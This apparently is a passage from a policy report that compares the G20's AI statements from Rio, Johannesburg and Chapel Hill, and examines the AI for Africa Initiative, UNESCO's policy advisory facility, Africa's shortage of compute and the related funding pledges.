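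The ministers warned that outdated or inflexible rules can unintentionally restrict innovation. They preferred "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", in which, for example, the authority that already regulates medical devices also regulates the AI in them. They wanted new rules only for problems that existing rules cannot handle. This approach to regulation is the third of three policy principles, after investment in research and help in bringing inventions to market. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) sets out all three in full and is addressed to all levels of government. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the document also advises against creating new regulatory bodies for AI and recommends considering the drawbacks of delaying a breakthrough product.

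The Japanese news agency Jiji Press summed up the outcome as a call to refrain from regulation that hinders innovation. The ministerial statement is milder. It repeatedly uses the phrase "where appropriate", and the ministers only "aim to" build policies informed by the principles.

| | Rio, 2024 (leaders) | Johannesburg, 2025 (leaders) | Chapel Hill, 2026 (ministers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A "pro-innovation" approach that limits risks | One of twelve concerns | Existing sector rules first, new rules for gaps |
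| International governance | Further discussions on it | Further discussions, subject not stated | National sovereignty, with room for international discussions |
| United Nations | A role alongside other forums | The same | No mention |
| Developing countries | A voice, and help with AI skills and institutions | A voice, and support for Africa in paragraph 47 | Attention to levels of development, and help with intellectual property systems |
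| Workers and AI | Rights, consultation, guidelines | No mention | Retraining, apprenticeships, career paths |
| G20 AI Principles | Leaders reaffirm them | Leaders reaffirm them | Ministers acknowledge them |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the case for the American approach at the opening session. According to Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, he argued that governments need not treat each new technology as an unprecedented policy problem. New technologies pass through similar stages, from basic research to widespread use, and governments can set general principles for those stages. He added that adopting the principles would not require countries to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators. The American approach has practical advantages. A sector regulator already knows its field and has legal powers, while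 a new AI agency would need time to acquire both. Patients or customers may lose out while a useful product waits for approval.

The approach works best when a product has an obvious regulator. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and answer legal questions, but no sector authority is responsible for the model itself. Governments could treat this as one of the gaps that justify new rules. If they also followed the advice against new regulatory bodies, they would have to make an existing authority responsible for these models.

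On sovereignty, the ministers called on members to develop their own policies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". In Johannesburg, the main promise was international cooperation. The legal effect is much the same, since neither text obliges a government to adopt or give up any AI law. But a government that wants common rules can quote more support from the Johannesburg text, despite its cuts, while the Chapel Hill text is more useful to one that wants to set its own.

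Members may have accepted the joint statement without changing their positions. The statement does not contain two proposals that China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, made at the meeting. He said the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a global governance framework with broad support, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

The statement also omits human rights, bias and human oversight, although the ministers refer to fundamental freedoms, privacy and accountability. They offered workers more than the Johannesburg leaders did, but in the form of training, without the concern for rights and consultation expressed at Rio. In a companion text on skills, the G20 ministers again acknowledged the 2019 AI Principles, the main AI policy that the South African and American presidencies share. The Star reports that the Carolina Principles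 will go to the leaders for formal adoption in Doral in December. Adoption would give the principles the same standing as the Johannesburg paragraphs.

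## The AI for Africa Initiative and UNESCO's advisory facility

In paragraph 46 of the Johannesburg declaration, the leaders note the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF), which UNESCO set up to advise governments on AI policy. In paragraph 47, they welcome the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union (AU). It is meant to help African countries obtain the computing power, skills, data and infrastructure they need to develop their own AI as well as buy it.

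### The compute gap

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but only about 1% of its AI compute, according to the African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*, an account of a 2025 policy meeting in Addis Ababa. At the same meeting, Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, put Africa's share of AI talent at 3%. The AU did not explain how it calculated either figure, so both are best read as rough estimates.

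In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, Tsado and Lee (2024) examined access to compute among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee co-founded, and found that only 5% had enough for research. One percent had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train AI, on their own premises. Another 4% rented GPUs through the cloud, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. That paid for roughly two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, which was already an old chip. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that restricts use. A developer in a G7 country might adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer might wait up to six days between adjustments. Zindi's members are not a representative sample of African developers, but the network is large enough to show that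 the shortage is widespread.

Electricity is another obstacle. In paragraph 23 of the declaration, the G20 leaders put the number of Africans without it at over 600 million.

Estimates of what Africa could gain are less reliable. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) reports in *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025) that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. That is roughly the continent's annual output, so the estimate is hard to believe. The ministry also puts Africa's share of the global AI market at 2.5% and its share of projected worldwide investment at 0.3%.

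### How the Initiative began

South African officials proposed the Initiative in the concept note for their AI task force. According to Timcke's copy of the note, they wanted it to speed up the AU's Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers had adopted in July 2024. It would address shortages of skills, jobs, digital infrastructure and compute, and help governments put ethical policies into practice. Harmse adds that the plans included training for African women. The officials expected "voluntary and in-kind commitments" from G20 members and companies, along with backing from UNESCO, the World Bank and the UN's telecommunications and labour agencies.

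According to the chair's statement of 30 September 2025, the AU developed the Initiative in collaboration with the South African presidency. The statement does not name the officials involved. Mataboge's department, which is responsible for AI policy at the AU Commission, probably did much of the work.

South Africa launched the Initiative at the AI for Africa conference in Cape Town, which opened on the day of the task force's ministerial meeting. Gungubele, the deputy communications minister, had promised a display of AI projects from all 54 African countries, meant to connect them with partners and investors. The conference officially ran for two days, but the timetable on the United Nations' *High-Level AI for Africa Conference* (2025) page lists only one session, from 3 to 6 p.m. on 30 September.

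In her *Keynote Statement*, Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, called for investment in compute, connectivity and data systems that work across borders. She also wanted Africans to turn their knowledge into intellectual property that they own. She ended by asking for "the expected support to AI4Africa initiative".

According to BMZ, much of the discussion was about how to raise money and technical help. Germany welcomed the outcome and expressed "strong interest" in the commitments of G20 members, but BMZ's account mentions no new German money. In its statement to the conference, the South Centre (2025) referred to an "AI for Africa Fund" that was still under consideration. Neither the chair's statement nor the declaration mentions such a fund.

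The concept note, the chair's statement and the declaration do not give the Initiative a budget, a secretariat, a list of members or numerical targets, or explain how a government or company would join. The G20's Compact with Africa, which encourages private investment, has a firmer basis. In paragraph 49 of the declaration, the leaders commend a second phase of the Compact, which runs until 2033 and is supported by a World Bank fund.

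### From the chair's statement to the declaration

The leaders took most of paragraphs 46 and 47 from the G20 chair's statement, but changed several important phrases.

| | Chair's statement, September 2025 | Leaders' declaration, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Africa Initiative | The meeting "acknowledged" it | The leaders "welcome" its launch |
| Who developed it | The AU, with the South African presidency | Not stated |
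| Compute, talent, datasets and infrastructure | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Money and technology | "Voluntary contributions" | The same |
| Sovereign AI | "Africa-centric" capabilities, based on long-term partnerships | The same |
| TPAF | The meeting "welcomed" it | The leaders "note" it |
| Whom TPAF supports | "G20 members and beyond" | "Countries" |
| Purpose of TPAF | AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest | AI policies that draw on "global experiences and research" |

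To "welcome" something signals approval, while to "note" or "acknowledge" it does not. The leaders therefore gave the Initiative more approval than the ministers' meeting had, and TPAF less.

The change from "will promote" to "encourage the promotion of" matters more. Instead of promising to promote access themselves, the leaders encourage someone else to do it, without specifying who. The same verb covers compute, talent, datasets and infrastructure, so the change weakens all four. However, only South Africa backed the stronger promise, while 19 members accepted the weaker version.

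Removing human rights from the sentence on TPAF has less practical effect. Human rights still appear among the concerns in paragraph 45, and UNESCO, not the G20, decides what advice TPAF gives. But if a government used TPAF's help to write a law that favoured surveillance, critics could no longer cite a leaders' statement that TPAF exists to support policies that respect human rights.

The declaration's AI section also lacks the chair's references to women's empowerment and to the African Continental Free Trade Area, which could give African AI companies a larger market.

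### What a voluntary contribution can buy

A donor that makes a voluntary contribution decides how much to give, in what form and to whom. It could pay for training, release a dataset, donate chips or offer credits for cloud services. It does not need to send anything through the Initiative.

Britain announced a contribution the day after the launch, in *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. The foreign ministry put £1 million into a £2.75 million programme to test which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the charity Community Jameel are its partners, and two specialist research organisations carry out the work. Britain also announced an AI safety centre at the University of Cape Town, the twelfth laboratory in an existing British and Canadian programme. Both projects could be useful, but neither directly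 supplies the chips that African developers lack, and the centre might well have opened without the Initiative.

Donors that want to provide compute can buy cloud credits or install chips in Africa. Tsado and Lee say that credits are quicker to arrange and seem less risky to donors. But the credits often run out within months, African users wait behind others for newer chips, and local engineers do not learn to run a computing cluster. They estimate that $1 million in credits would give ten startups five hours a day on an A100 for two years. The same money spent on local chips would give 15 startups ten hours a day for at least five years, or about seven and a half times as many hours in total.

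The real advantage of local chips is probably smaller. Tsado and Lee's figures for cloud users imply a price of about $17 an hour, but their comparison implies about $33. At the lower price, the advantage would fall by half. The result also depends on the cost of power, cooling and repairs. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, works on local chip projects and so has an interest in the outcome. Even so, the comparison gives donors a good reason to consider local chips where electricity is reliable.

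### What "sovereign" could mean

In paragraph 47, the leaders encourage "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" but do not define the term. Sovereign AI usually means that a country or region can build and run AI with infrastructure, data and skills it controls. Control is a matter of degree, since a government may have data centres on its territory but depend on a foreign company for the chips, software or model.

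In *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation*, Gungubele told delegates in April 2025 that South Africa would receive 3,000 GPUs by June through a partnership with Nvidia and the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. He called the investment a foundation for Africa's "digital sovereignty". Chips in South Africa would give local developers more control than cloud credits would, and would let them train models in African languages without sending their data abroad. The developers would still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for replacements.

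Haddadi argued in Cape Town that sovereignty "does, however, not mean isolation" and that Africa should enter partnerships from a position of strength. This position is realistic, since few countries make advanced chips, but it also allows foreign companies to describe almost any product as sovereign. Microsoft and Domyn, a company that builds language models, used the term for a guidance service that connects African developers with funding and expertise.

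It is also unclear who would be sovereign. Africa has more than 50 governments, and most could not afford a large computing centre of their own. IT-Online reports that African ministers at AfricaCom, a technology conference in Cape Town, backed shared computing infrastructure and models in local languages. Sharing would reduce costs, but many countries would rely on a neighbour's electricity supply, laws and political stability instead of on an American company.

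### What TPAF offers governments

South African officials intended TPAF to help G20 members and poorer countries develop national AI strategies, policies and laws. Gungubele described it as a way to share knowledge about AI policy, ethics and regulation. For example, a ministry with few AI specialists could study how other countries had handled a problem before drafting its own rules.

Much of TPAF seems to be a website. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* (2025) describes it as a "web-based resource and assistance facility". The United Nations' *UN AI Resource Hub* links to it as a tool to "design, adopt, and monitor AI policy", and ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* lists it among several specialised resources. It is unclear from these descriptions whether UNESCO also sends experts or reviews draft laws when a government asks.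 It is also unclear which governments, if any, have used TPAF.

Audrey Azoulay, who led UNESCO until November 2025, said it had helped 29 African countries with their AI policies. Twelve of them, including Senegal, Gabon and Kenya, had completed national strategies, according to Seneweb. These figures describe UNESCO's wider work, not the use of TPAF, but they suggest that governments want such advice and that UNESCO has the experience to provide it.

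### The money announced around the Initiative

Several larger programmes have similar aims, and their funding is easily confused with the Initiative's. The United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa under the name AI for Development, but this pledge is separate from the Initiative, and paragraph 47 does not refer to it.

The B20 business forum announced a $100 million Digital Inclusion Fund for African startups. WeeTracker's headline presents the fund as a result of the summit, but the plan came from a business task force whose chair works for the technology investor Naspers. The fund would combine ordinary investment with money on easier terms to reduce the risk for commercial investors. It covers internet access, financial services, education, health and farming technology, so only part of it might go to AI. In late November 2025, its organisers were still looking for lead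 investors and had not opened applications.

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is older than the Initiative. G7 leaders endorsed it in 2024. Italy's industry ministry backs it, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs it from Rome. It opened in June 2025 with 25 partnerships, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). One of its programmes gives African companies with working AI products six months of cloud credits and technical advice. The hub put the shortfall in African compute investment at $30 billion. Its 14 partner countries include Egypt, Kenya and Ethiopia but not South Africa or Nigeria, so it could not simply take over the work of a continent-wide platform.

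The hub has continued to add projects. *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that African developers and European companies signed new agreements in June 2026. In September, the hub, the African Development Bank, Google and the training company Apolitical started a free AI course for African officials, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026).

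The African Development Bank and UNDP also launched an AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. In October a UNDP delegation visited the bank to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund, which would anchor a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

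### Delivery and the case for a voluntary platform

Neither the African Union nor UNESCO appears to have published any results from the AI for Africa Initiative or TPAF by early December 2026.

Supporters see value in bringing Africa's needs together in one place. The South Centre called the Initiative "timely and important" because a few actors control most of the world's data and compute, which could leave African countries dependent on foreign platforms. It also praised the effort to align legal, ethical and technical policies. A voluntary platform could do this fairly cheaply. Common rules on data, for instance, would make it easier for a company in Kenya to train a model with partners in Senegal.

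TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* asked after the summit who would run the Initiative, whether it would attract "real money" and how soon researchers and startups could use what it built. Neville Matjie, who heads South Africa's national marketing agency, told TechCabal that technology companies could use the declaration to put pressure on their governments. In the same article, Kirton wanted African governments to commit their own budgets and strengthen their regulators. Both suggestions put much of the burden on African governments, many of which have little money to spare. The G20 leaders acknowledged in paragraph 14 that debt limits what poorer countries can invest.

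More compute would not determine who benefits from it. Research ICT Africa's *RIA hosts United Nations Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) warned at the time of the launch that AI could worsen inequality within Africa without shared resources and policies centred on human rights. African AI is already concentrated in a few places. Mataboge said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of funding for AI startups in the first quarter of 2025. Donors that fund only projects ready to use their money will probably choose these countries again.

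The G20's record in Africa partly supports both sides. *G20 Commitments to Africa* (Giannaros and Olwagen, 2025) reviews the group's promises since 2008 and finds uneven progress, with persistent gaps in infrastructure investment. It calls for a narrower focus and systematic follow-up. But it also describes a food security programme that the G20 launched in 2010. The programme approved first grants of $244 million for Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Bangladesh and Togo. Government contributions to it were also voluntary, so voluntary funding does not rule out results.

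Unlike the food programme, which had a fund and could approve grants, the AI for Africa Initiative has no fund and no specific projects. T20 South Africa's *AI and Africa*, a paper from the G20's network of think tanks, proposed projects that donors could cost and then check were delivered: cloud computing centres in Africa, AI research institutes at African universities, and scholarships.
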